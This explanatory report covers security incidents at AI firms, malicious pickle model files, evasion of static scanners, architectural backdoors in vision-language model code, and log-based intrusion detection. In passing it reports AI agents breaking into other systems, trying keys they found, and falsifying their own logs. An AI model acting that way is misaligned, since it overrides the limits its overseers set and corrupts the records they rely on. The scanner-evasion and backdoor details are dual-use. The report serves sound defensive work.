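The reports differ on when the outsiders first got in, so nobody can work out how long the access went unnoticed. Only a dated access log from Anthropic or the contractor could establish the date.

It is also unclear how the Mercor breach began. Press accounts trace it to a poisoned release of LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use to send requests to different models. This is plausible because such a library handles the keys to every model it connects to. But a company's use of LiteLLM does not show that its intruder came in that way. An investigator would have to establish that Mercor installed the bad release, that the malware ran there, and that the intruder used what it collected. The LiteLLM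 explanation seems likely but is unproven, and the further link from Mercor to Mythos is weaker still.

### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Intruders got into Fireworks AI's systems twice in one month. The company runs models for other companies, which send it their data and receive the answers. It has more than 10,000 customers.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) dates the discovery of the first intrusion to 6 October. Somebody had used Fireworks' internal credentials to open customers' accounts. Fireworks said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. "Secrets" here means credentials. Fireworks attributes the intrusion to a criminal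 group seeking money. It is not public how the group obtained the internal credentials, or how long it had been using them by 6 October.

The second intrusion came through a supplier. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that access to reach the machines and run their own job, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed suspicious activity the same day, according to Inc. Russia, making this the fastest detection of the five incidents. Even so, the breach included tens of thousands of files, some of which held customer data, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

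Customers found out more slowly.

On 9 October, Fireworks told the ride-hailing company Uber that someone had accessed Uber's Fireworks account. Gil reports in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* that it took until 13 October to establish that the intruders had reached drivers' personal data. Uber's notice to drivers in California is dated 10 November, five weeks after Fireworks discovered the breach. Gil counted at least 7,870 affected people in three US states, while Inc. Russia gives a total of nearly 150,000 drivers.

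Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, learned on 2 November of an incident at Fireworks and cut its connection to the company. Fireworks did not say until 6 November that the intruders might have reached Notion customers' data. The dates suggest that the second intrusion was responsible, which would mean Notion waited 13 days for that information. The exposed data included transcripts of people's conversations with AI, from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

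Cursor, which makes a code editor, was the worst affected. The intruder obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks. According to Cursor's statement, as summarised by Inc. Russia, the intruder then found more credentials in the exposed data and used them to publish a malicious extension (an add-on for code editors). Cursor warned its customers on 30 October and blocked the last activity it saw on 1 November. It took about a week for the attack on a cloud provider to lead to malware published with credentials from a company two steps away.

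Fireworks says its troubles are part of a wider wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's access to language models and use or sell it. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves' access. A bill can alert users to misuse, as OpenCode's users found, but the charges can grow very large before anyone reads it. A thief who makes only a modest number of requests may never raise the bill enough to be noticed.

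### Who noticed first

| Case | Way in | What the intruders reached | Who noticed first | How long it took | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 2025 | Access tokens stolen after a break-in at Salesloft | Customer records at hundreds of companies | Unclear | 12 days from the first copying to cancelled tokens; months from the first break-in | Who saw it first |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Reportedly a contractor's access, with information from the Mercor breach | Use of a restricted model | Unclear; press reports made it public | Unknown | The start date; the part played by LiteLLM |
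| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A malicious dataset and exposed credentials | Internal clusters, credentials, private code, five customer datasets | Hugging Face | Two or three days; OpenAI took nine to recognise its agents | The agents' motive |
| Fireworks, first intrusion, October 2026 | Fireworks' own internal credentials | Billing details, credentials, datasets, incomplete models | Apparently Fireworks | Unknown | How the credentials leaked; when the intrusion began |
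| Fireworks, second intrusion, October 2026 | A cloud provider | Development machines, customer data, model weights | Fireworks | The same day | Whose weights they were |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | An old system awaiting shutdown | Keys to other companies' models | Some users, through spending alerts, or OpenCode | Hours for those users | How the intruders entered; whether distillation was the purpose |

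The companies that caught an intruder themselves did so by monitoring their computers. Hugging Face connected signals in its security records, and OpenAI's tool detected odd account activity. OpenCode's users caught an intruder by watching their money. Nobody noticed an intrusion because a model began to answer strangely, as one would expect, since no one had reported a change to a model in any of these incidents.

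Companies that had entrusted data or keys to a supplier were in a worse position. Uber's data was on Fireworks' systems, so the theft left no trace on Uber's own, and Uber depended on Fireworks to notice the theft and report it. The OpenCode case is an exception because the thieves had to use the stolen keys at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, where the keys' owners had accounts and could see the charges, whereas a stolen dataset generates no charges for its owner to see.

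The times in the table are also not fully comparable, because some run from the first break-in and others from the first theft, and two are unknown. The report of same-day detection at Fireworks comes from the company itself, which was still investigating the breach at the time.

### What the public record leaves out

There is no confirmed public case of someone stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) or finding a malicious backdoor in a deployed frontier model.

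Fireworks comes closest on the first count. The company has confirmed that intruders reached incomplete models, and Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data exposed. But Fireworks mainly serves models whose weights anybody can download. An incomplete model in a customer's account is presumably that customer's own work and may be worth stealing, but nobody has identified one as a frontier model. The evidence on backdoors is Matsuoka's review, which covers events only up to August 2026.

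How much comfort an operator should take from this depends on how incidents become public, and several things keep them out of sight.

A company may not disclose a breach to the public. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI and stole information about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, on the grounds that no customer or partner data was involved. Astera's *Внутренний онлайн-форум OpenAI был взломан хакерами в прошлом году* (2024) summarises the New York Times report that revealed the breach a year later.

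The duty to notify people whose data was stolen also skews the public record. Uber filed notices with several US states because the stolen data included drivers' personal information. A training recipe contains no such information, so its theft would not require these notices. Public filings therefore include many thefts of personal data and few thefts of technology, whatever the true proportions are.

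Whether the public learns of a breach can also depend on whether it has an outside victim. OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's package server by 26 June, and OpenAI handled it internally. The public learned of the break-in two months later, from a report OpenAI wrote because the agents had gone on to attack someone else.

Even when incidents are disclosed, the first notice tends to understate them. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data; its later timeline included the five datasets. In early October, Fireworks disclosed unauthorised access to accounts, and in November it reported the stolen credentials, datasets and incomplete models.

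Finally, the record contains only incidents that somebody noticed, and these intruders were easy to notice because they ran thousands of commands, ran up bills or published malware. Somebody who slowly copied a weights file through an account that normally handles it would do none of those things, and somebody who planted a backdoor would have no reason to do anything until they wanted to trigger it. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence against conspicuous thefts than against inconspicuous ones, and an operator cannot estimate how likely either is from five incidents selected this way.

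## How is malicious code in model files and software found?

The intruder at Hugging Face got in by uploading a dataset that made a server run code. A model file can also run code on the computer of anyone who downloads it, and this code can do harm before the model answers any questions. Operators look for malicious code by reading the file or running it somewhere isolated. They can also check that the file matches the one a trusted developer published.

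### How a model file can carry code

To share a model, a developer saves objects from a computer's memory to a file, and the user's software rebuilds them from it. Python, the main programming language for AI, has a built-in format for this called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, which the loading software carries out in order. Some instructions can call almost any function available to Python, including ones that start other programs. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. Malicious pickle models found on Hugging Face have stolen credentials and given outsiders remote control of the user's computer.

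Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the numbers that make up a model's weights, so the file contains no code to run when it is loaded. This makes loading much safer, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure excludes older repositories, so the two can't be compared to measure a decline. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it.

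A restricted loader makes pickle safer by letting a file call only the functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has used one by default since late 2024. But some legitimate models call functions outside the list. Of 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled, 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's loader would block, and some libraries turn the protection off so that their models will open. The team's system, PickleBall, builds a separate list for each library from its source code. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

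A safe format for weights does not protect users from other files in the same folder. A model with a new architecture often comes with Python code that defines the architecture. Users have to turn on a setting before this code will run, but it then has the same permissions as any other program they start. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, examined around 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing sites. Much of the code in a repository never runs when the model loads, so they first traced which parts the loading software could reach and then checked those parts for weaknesses.

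The libraries on the inference server are also a risk. A poisoned update, such as the LiteLLM release that press accounts link to the Mercor breach, can do damage even when the model files contain no malicious code.

### Reading a file and running it

**Static analysis** examines code without running it. Most scanners of model files find the functions that a pickle file would call and compare them with a list of dangerous functions, a list of approved ones, or both. These scanners are quick. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) measured a median of 0.07 seconds per model for PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses.

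An attacker can get past such a list by using an unlisted function with the same effect, or by packing the pickle in a way that the loading software can open but the scanner cannot. Qin and colleagues also found that a file can change what a later instruction refers to, so the name of the dangerous function does not appear where a scanner looks for it. ModelScan, another widely used scanner, passed both of their test files as clean.

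Lists also cause false alarms, because a function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. For example, many image-recognition models use a basic Python function to fetch one of their own parts by name. Attackers can use this function too, so scanners flag these harmless models.

Results are less predictable for other formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes a test of the scanners whose verdicts appear on Hugging Face. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, reported no issue with any test model, and PickleScan classified every test attack as "not a pickle". A scanner from the security company JFrog flagged a malicious model in the Keras format that Protect AI's scanner missed. Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict, so one correct detection is enough to warn the user.

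**Dynamic analysis** runs the code in isolation and records what it does. ModelShield, a system built by Ali and Case, loads a model, gives it an invented input such as a random image, and records each request to the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. Loading a harmless model can produce thousands of these requests, so ModelShield links each one to the step that caused it and compares the sequence with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. For example, it raises an alarm if the code opens a password file and then sends out a similar amount of data, but not if the code only opens the file.

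Disguising the code matters less against a dynamic scanner, because the code must still carry out its malicious actions when it runs. In one test, ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion methods, and none of the four static scanners did. But a dynamic scanner detects only what happens during its own run. It can miss code that activates only on a particular input or date, needs a software package that is not installed, or works only on Windows.

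#### How often the scanners are wrong

Two groups published error rates for scanners in late 2026. Ali and Case used the 84 malicious and 252 harmless models that Kellas and colleagues had collected. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, including nearly all of the same files. They also tested their own scanner, DITTO. It steps through a file's pickle instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to assess whether the file's use of each suspicious function looks malicious.

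| Tool | Method | Malicious missed (Ali and Case) | Harmless flagged (Ali and Case) | Malicious missed (Qin and colleagues) | Harmless flagged (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Static | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | Static | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | Static | 97.6% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | Static | 2.4% | 36.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
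| DITTO | Simulated loading and a language model | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0.7% |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 44.0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The results for Fickling conflict. Ali and Case report that it could not read PyTorch's file packages and found only two of the 84 malicious models, while Qin and colleagues report that it read almost everything and missed 1.2%. Both groups tested mostly the same malicious files, so the difference probably comes from the tool's version, its settings or how each group counted failed scans. Both report that Fickling flags practically every harmless model, which makes its alarms nearly useless.

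When calculating a tool's miss rate, Qin and colleagues also leave out files that the tool could not scan. ModelScan finished scanning only 79.3% of their files, so its 8.4% miss rate makes it look better than it is. Their harmless files include hundreds for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe, so PickleScan's false-positive rate might be lower on more typical files.

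DITTO's results depend on the language model that makes the final judgement. When GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default model, DITTO missed 24 malicious models, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack. It made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A language model that reads an attacker's file is also exposed to prompt injection. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but Qin and colleagues describe this test as preliminary.

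ModelShield's 44% miss rate overstates how much harmful code it missed. Of the 37 models it missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful (16 of these only printed a message), four were broken, and one contained no malicious code. The other nine needed Windows or missing software, and ModelShield caught five of these once its developers installed the right packages.

Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 newly uploaded models on three sites and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Nineteen of these acted only when somebody used the model, so a scanner that stopped after loading would have missed them. One had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. It was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. That mismatch is a warning sign that an operator can check for without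 special tools.

The four static scanners found between 29% and 93% of the 41. This comparison favours ModelShield because all 41 were models it had already found. In a fairer check on 10,000 of the models, the static scanners together flagged 565, and a manual review confirmed that eight of these were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight.

The static scanners produced about 70 false alarms for every malicious model they found. False alarms outnumber real detections whenever attacks are rare. Even at DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7%, a batch of 10,000 pickle files containing eight malicious ones would produce about 70 false alarms. An operator therefore needs people to investigate the alarms, or a policy of rejecting every flagged file.

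### Why no scanner can be perfect

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can identify every virus without error. He showed that assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction.

1. Suppose that the checker can examine any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly, either "virus" or "not a virus".
2. The checker is itself a program, so a programmer can put a copy of it inside a new program, P.
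3. P runs the checker on P's own code. If the answer is "virus", P stops. If the answer is "not a virus", P copies itself into other programs.
4. If the checker answers "virus", P never spreads, so it is not a virus and the answer is wrong.
5. If the checker answers "not a virus", P spreads, so it is a virus and the answer is wrong again.

The checker's answer about P is wrong either way, so it cannot be perfect. The argument also holds if P steals a password instead of copying itself, so it covers malware that is not a virus.

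Cohen proved that every checker must get at least one program wrong, but not that it will get many wrong or that those programs will be common. A scanner that caught 95% of the malicious files people actually upload would still be useful.

The proof also applies only to a checker that must correctly answer yes or no for every program. A restricted loader avoids the problem by refusing any file that calls an unapproved function, without deciding whether the file is malicious. It can block every unapproved call, but it also rejects some harmless models. The problem does not arise with safetensors files, because they contain no program.

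### Why clean source code does not prove a clean program

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the form that the computer runs. A tampered compiler can add malicious code during the translation, and reading the source code would not reveal it.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how he had altered a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and secretly added a way in. Anyone who read the login program's source code would have found nothing wrong with it. *Trojan horses* (LeFebvre, 1985) quotes his description.

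But they could still have found the alteration in the compiler's own source code. A compiler is itself a program, and people use an existing compiler to translate each new version. Thompson therefore made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source, and the clean source code would still produce a tampered compiler, which would produce a tampered login program.

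The online notes *Trusting Trust* report that Thompson actually did this inside his organisation, and that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. A mistake in the hidden code caused the growth, so a more careful version might have gone unnoticed.

In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted code safe. The computer scientist David Wheeler later developed a partial remedy. An investigator translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to translate the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the process is exactly repeatable, an unexplained difference is a sign of tampering. The method works unless both compilers contain the same hidden change.

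An operator of an AI system has the same problem when it installs a prebuilt inference library. Reading the library's public source code does not show that the installed copy was built from that code.

### What hashes, signatures and attestation can prove

A **hash** is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

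A **digital signature** connects the file to a publisher. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key that only it should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file.

A **provenance record** describes how a model file was made, including the training data, the code and any earlier model it builds on. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the operator can use these records to find the affected models. A signature on the record shows who vouches for it, but the record can still be wrong.

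**Attestation** applies a similar idea to a running machine. A security chip in the server takes the hash of each piece of software as it starts and signs the list of hashes with a key that stays inside the chip. The operator compares the list with the expected values before sending the server secrets such as the key that decrypts the weights. This can reveal that somebody has replaced the inference software, but not that the approved version has a flaw. It can also miss an intruder who takes over a program after it has started, since that may not change the list.

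#### A matching hash

Suppose a developer publishes a model with a hash that begins 7c41. The engineering firm from the earlier examples downloads the model from another site, calculates the hash of its copy and gets the same 64 characters. The firm knows it has exactly the file the developer published.

A matching hash does not show whether the developer's original file was clean. If somebody had planted a backdoor before the developer calculated the hash, the hash starting with 7c41 would be that of the tampered file, and every exact copy would match it.

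The first three cases in this table are based on attacks that Siddiq and colleagues describe.

| What happened | Does the file match the hash posted with it? | Does it carry the original developer's valid signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered the file during the download or in the firm's own storage | No | No |
| An intruder took over the developer's account and replaced both the file and the hash | Yes | No, unless the intruder also had the signing key |
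| An attacker published an altered copy under another name, with a new hash | Yes | No |
| Malicious code or a backdoor got into the file before the developer signed it | Yes | Yes |

The check is stronger if the firm gets the hash or public key from somewhere other than the download page. The check should cover every file that comes with the model, because a matching hash for the weights doesn't verify the Python code that comes with them. The firm should also repeat the check each time it loads the model, in case somebody has altered the stored copy.

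Once the firm has scanned and tested one copy, it can also use the hash to confirm that all its servers are running an identical copy.

### Backdoors in a model's architecture code

The Python code that comes with a model can also contain a backdoor that does nothing a malware scanner would look for. In July 2026, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues tested this on models that work with both images and text, in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. They added a few lines to the architecture code that check the input for a trigger word. If the word is there, the code adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations at one layer (a stage of the calculation), which pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, the code adds zero.

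In one test, the trigger made two models refuse 98.7% to 100% of ordinary questions about images. In another, it made them classify every harmful image as harmless. Without the trigger, they were as accurate as before.

These added lines only do arithmetic. ModelShield's patterns describe actions such as opening files and making network connections, so a scanner like it would not flag them. Ordinary fine-tuning would not remove the trigger check either, because the check is in the code, not the learned weights. But a person can, in principle, find this backdoor by reading the code, which is not possible with a backdoor learned in training.

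Briglia and colleagues tested whether 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them PhD students, would notice a backdoor in model code. Each participant received a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. They had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, and they weren't told that anything might be wrong. Eight preferred the backdoored code for Qwen3-VL and ten preferred it for BLIP. Nobody raised a security concern.

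The researchers then told the participants that there might be a backdoor, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several people marked harmless code as suspicious instead.

The backdoor made up 1% to 1.5% of each file and looked like the calculations around it. Reviewers tended to judge the code by how familiar and readable it was, and this code was both. The study was small, and five minutes is far less than a serious audit would take. However, the participants had only four files to read and did not have to find them in a large repository. An operator with a trusted copy of the original code has a much easier task, because it can compare the two versions automatically and read only the lines that differ.

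#### Detecting the backdoor from activations

Briglia and colleagues also built a detector that monitors the model's activations while it runs. The activations at each layer can be pictured as an arrow whose direction normally changes in a fairly regular way from layer to layer. The attacker's added numbers disturb this pattern.

The detector measures the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It compares each layer with the next, which gives 12 measurements for BLIP. For Qwen3-VL, it makes three comparisons at each of 36 steps, for a total of 108.

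An isolation forest, a standard method, then looks for unusual sets of measurements. It repeatedly divides the examples at random and counts how many divisions it takes to separate one from the rest. Unusual examples take fewer divisions. The researchers trained it only on clean inputs, so an operator could use it without an example of the backdoor.

The detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) on BLIP and wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. If an assistant received 10,000 harmless questions a day, the detector would raise about 990 false alarms at the BLIP rate and 260 at the Qwen3-VL rate.

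The researchers could also trace an alarm back to the word that caused it, correctly identifying the trigger in 99.8% of the Qwen3-VL cases and 94% of the BLIP cases. An investigator could then search the code and past requests for that trigger.

The detector cannot find a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, and it needs white-box access to the model. Briglia and colleagues tested it only on their own backdoors, each of which changed the activations at a single layer. They warn that an attacker who knew about the detector could spread the change over several layers and make it harder to detect.

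## How do operators spot an intruder in their servers and accounts?

A file scanner cannot catch an intruder who logs in with a working credential, as happened in the Drift and Fireworks cases. That kind of intruder leaves traces mostly in logs, the records that computers keep of logins, opened files and network connections. An operator can search the logs for details known from earlier attacks, look for activity that is unusual for an account, or plant bait and wait for someone to take it.

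### Signatures, anomalies and decoys

**Signature detection** compares the logs with a list of details from past attacks, such as the hash of a piece of malware or the network address of a criminal's server. The operator needs a current list, which security companies compile from the attacks they investigate. A match is quick to find, and staff know at once roughly what kind of attack they face.

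Lists of known threats miss new attacks. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, identified 224 malware families in the campaigns it investigated in 2025 and had only just begun tracking 126 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports*. Lists of bad addresses have a similar gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent their commands through ordinary public services that nobody blacklists, such as text-sharing sites. An intruder with a stolen credential may use no malware or suspicious address.

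**Anomaly detection** flags activity that differs from what is normal for an account. Suppose a program at the engineering firm has opened the same three stored passwords every night for two months. An alarm set at ten passwords would not have gone off in that time, but it would if someone used the program's account to open 200. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends this approach because attackers now change their servers quickly and write custom malware that runs only in memory. It suggests looking for unusually large data requests and odd uses of the tokens that connect one company's service to another's. Both checks would have applied to Drift, where the tokens were valid but the amount of data was unusual.

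The method depends on a clean baseline. If an intruder was already inside when the firm measured normal activity, the intrusion counts as normal. A patient intruder can also stay below the limit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that some groups now use only the tools already on a victim's machines and imitate the victim's administrators. Analysts can partly compensate by sorting permitted activity by rarity and reading the rarest entries themselves.

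A **decoy credential**, or honeytoken, is a password or key that opens nothing of value and that no honest person or program has a reason to use. The operator leaves it where an intruder would look, such as a settings file, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. This takes no list of past attacks and no baseline. False alarms should be rare, though the operator's own security scanners can cause them, and so can its agents. An agent that is stuck on a task may try whatever keys it finds, as OpenAI's test agents did in July. (An operator would probably want to know about that anyway.)

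An untouched decoy is weak evidence that no intruder is present. An intruder who already has the right credential doesn't need to look for another, and a careful one may recognise the decoy.

### One stolen credential, step by step

Suppose the engineering firm has a program that collects new manuals every night for fine-tuning. The program has its own account with the firm's cloud provider. An employee accidentally publishes the account's key, and a stranger finds it.

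| What the stranger does | Record | Check that could catch it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in with the key | The cloud provider's account log, with the time, network address and software used | A key that has always come from one server appears at a new address, or at two addresses at once | Staff moved the program to another server |
| Searches for more credentials | The password store's log, including refused requests | Many reads within minutes, requests the account has no right to make, or use of a decoy | A new version of the program needs more passwords |
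| Opens the weights store | The storage service's log of file reads | An account that has never read weights does so, with no scheduled job to explain it | A researcher has started a new experiment |

Several of these checks appear in a list of detection rules that the security company Elastic published after the Hugging Face attack. One rule is based on the fact that intruders who find a key often don't know whose it is, so they ask the cloud service which account it belongs to. The nightly program has no reason to ask this, so the first time it does justifies an alarm.

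The address check fails if the intruder is running code on the program's own server, because the key is then used from its usual address. Hugging Face's intruder started this way. In that case, the useful records are on the server itself. They might show a program that normally only processes data starting a command shell or opening files that contain credentials.

Cloud storage services, where a firm may keep its model weights, often don't log individual file reads unless the customer turns that logging on, and some customers leave it off because a busy store produces so many entries. If the firm encrypts its weights and keeps the decryption key in a separate service, that service's log provides a second record of who opened them.

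None of the three alarms is convincing alone. **Correlation** means joining entries from different logs that concern the same account or machine. If the firm has 500 accounts and each check wrongly flags an account on 1% of days, each check produces about five false alarms a day. If the errors were independent, the chance of all three checks wrongly flagging the same account on the same day would be one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Across 500 accounts, that is about one false alarm every five and a half years.

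Routine work can set off several warning signs at once. When staff move a training job to new servers, its account appears at a new address, fetches its passwords and loads a checkpoint, all within minutes. An alarm that combines these signs will therefore be wrong far more often than multiplying their separate error rates suggests, and the firm can reduce these false alarms only by checking them against its schedule of planned jobs.

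Correlation also requires logs in one place, synchronized clocks, and someone who responds. Hugging Face's first notice credited correlation with catching the July intrusion. The company later gave a fuller account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts were not rated as severe as they should have been, and nobody had a unified view of what was happening. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were eventually connected, but late.

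Elastic sells a product that uses a language model to join alerts in this way. It demonstrated the product on a replay of the Hugging Face attack, built from public reports and mock data. The demonstration illustrates the idea but doesn't show how many real attacks the product would catch.

### What is harder in AI operations

A burst of file reads at three in the morning is suspicious in an ordinary office, but at an AI developer it may be a training job. Agents make intruders even harder to spot because they open many files and retry commands that fail.

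Elastic advises against exempting approved agents from alarms, since an intruder who takes over an approved agent would inherit the exemption. It suggests ignoring routine activity, such as repeated software installations, but keeping the alarms for actions that matter whoever takes them, such as reading credentials or contacting an unfamiliar address. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) illustrates the risk with QUIETVAULT, malware that used an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine to search for access tokens. The search could therefore look like the work of a program that the employee used every day.

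Elastic also lists signs that an intruder is an AI agent, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following an expert move with a malformed command. Many legitimate agents do the same, so these signs are more useful for understanding an alarm than for raising one, and Elastic recommends using them that way.

Many accounts belong to programs. A program has no phone for a second login step, and staff can't contact it to confirm a login from another country. It behaves more regularly than a person, which helps anomaly detection, but nobody may notice if it has too much access. At Hugging Face, a shared account used to connect systems had administrator rights over several clusters because of an old configuration error. A stolen credential for that account gave the intruder all those rights. Sharing also makes the logs less useful, since every program using the account appears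 under the same name.

Researchers' work, by contrast, changes from week to week, and they may have good reasons to open checkpoints, datasets and code they have never touched before. An account reading a file for the first time is therefore a strong sign of an intruder if the account belongs to the nightly program, but a weak one if it belongs to a researcher.

Contractors may work on computers that the operator doesn't manage, so the operator can see their logins but not the malware that might have stolen their passwords. Some contractors are themselves intruders. North Korean IT workers take remote jobs under false identities and receive genuine credentials from their employers, so there is no stolen password to detect. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, these workers went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

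### What an agent's own log adds

If the engineering firm's server log shows the assistant's credential opening the wrong file, a log of the assistant's tool calls can help narrow down the cause. The tool-call log needs to record what the assistant read before each action, which tool it called, what input it sent, and what the tool returned.

An investigator first looks for a tool call that matches the entry in the server's log. If there isn't one, somebody is probably using the credential outside the agent, or has altered the agent's log. If there is a match, and the agent had just read a supplier's catalogue containing instructions to open the file, prompt injection is the likely cause. A backdoor is harder to establish because the investigator might see only an ordinary request followed by an action nobody asked for, and would have to repeat the request with small changes to find what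 triggers the action.

The comparison works only if the agent cannot alter its own log. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified theirs.

Operators also have to read their logs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' computers during tests without their usual safeguards. The models had internet access because the test environment was misconfigured. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar writes that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its systems would have caught the problem unprompted. This is a critic's interpretation, but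 the dates, which the letter attributes to Anthropic, support the narrower point that the evidence existed long before anyone looked for it.

Anthropic has since automated part of the work. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* quotes the company's announcement of a new classifier (a program that sorts cases into types) that monitors for models aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags such behavior, it blocks the model's tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

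Anthropic opened a test version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to customers on 23 November 2026. The service looks for misuse spread over many requests that seem harmless one at a time. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, connects it with an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which attackers divided the work among several agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. When the service finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a case listing the relevant transcripts. The customer's security staff can load the case into the system that holds their other logs. The conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, an arrangement meant for companies that don't let Anthropic retain their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

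Both tools monitor what a model does, so neither would detect a person who used a stolen key to open the weights store directly. Operators still need ordinary account and storage logs for that. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among the areas where the company must "quickly and dramatically improve".

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

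The best regular figures come from Mandiant, whose 2026 report covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. The median dwell time, the time between an intruder's arrival and detection, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. For espionage, it was 122 days. An intruder seeking a developer's model weights or methods may resemble a spy more than a typical criminal.

| Who first alerted the victim | All cases in 2025 | Ransomware cases |
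|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Nearly half the victims learned of the break-in from someone else. Ransomware gangs account for much of the last row because they lock a victim's files and demand payment, which reveals the break-in.

Help Net Security reports that victims who found the intruder themselves took a median of about nine days, compared with 25 days for those told by an outside organisation. An outsider can be the first to report an intruder only when the victim has missed it, so the second group contains the harder cases, and the gap doesn't show that better monitoring would save 16 days.

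The sample is also far from random, because it includes only organisations that found out about an attack and brought in Mandiant. It leaves out undiscovered intrusions, which are presumably the longest, and this biases the figure downwards. Minor intrusions that a company's own staff dealt with quickly are missing too, which biases it the other way. Technology companies made up the largest share of cases, at 17%, but the report does not give separate times for AI developers.

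Even a short dwell time can give an intruder long enough to let in another group. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the group that broke in passed its access to a second group. The median delay before the second group had access was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. An operator that leaves a minor malware alert until the next morning may by then face a different and more dangerous intruder.

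### Establishing what the intruder touched

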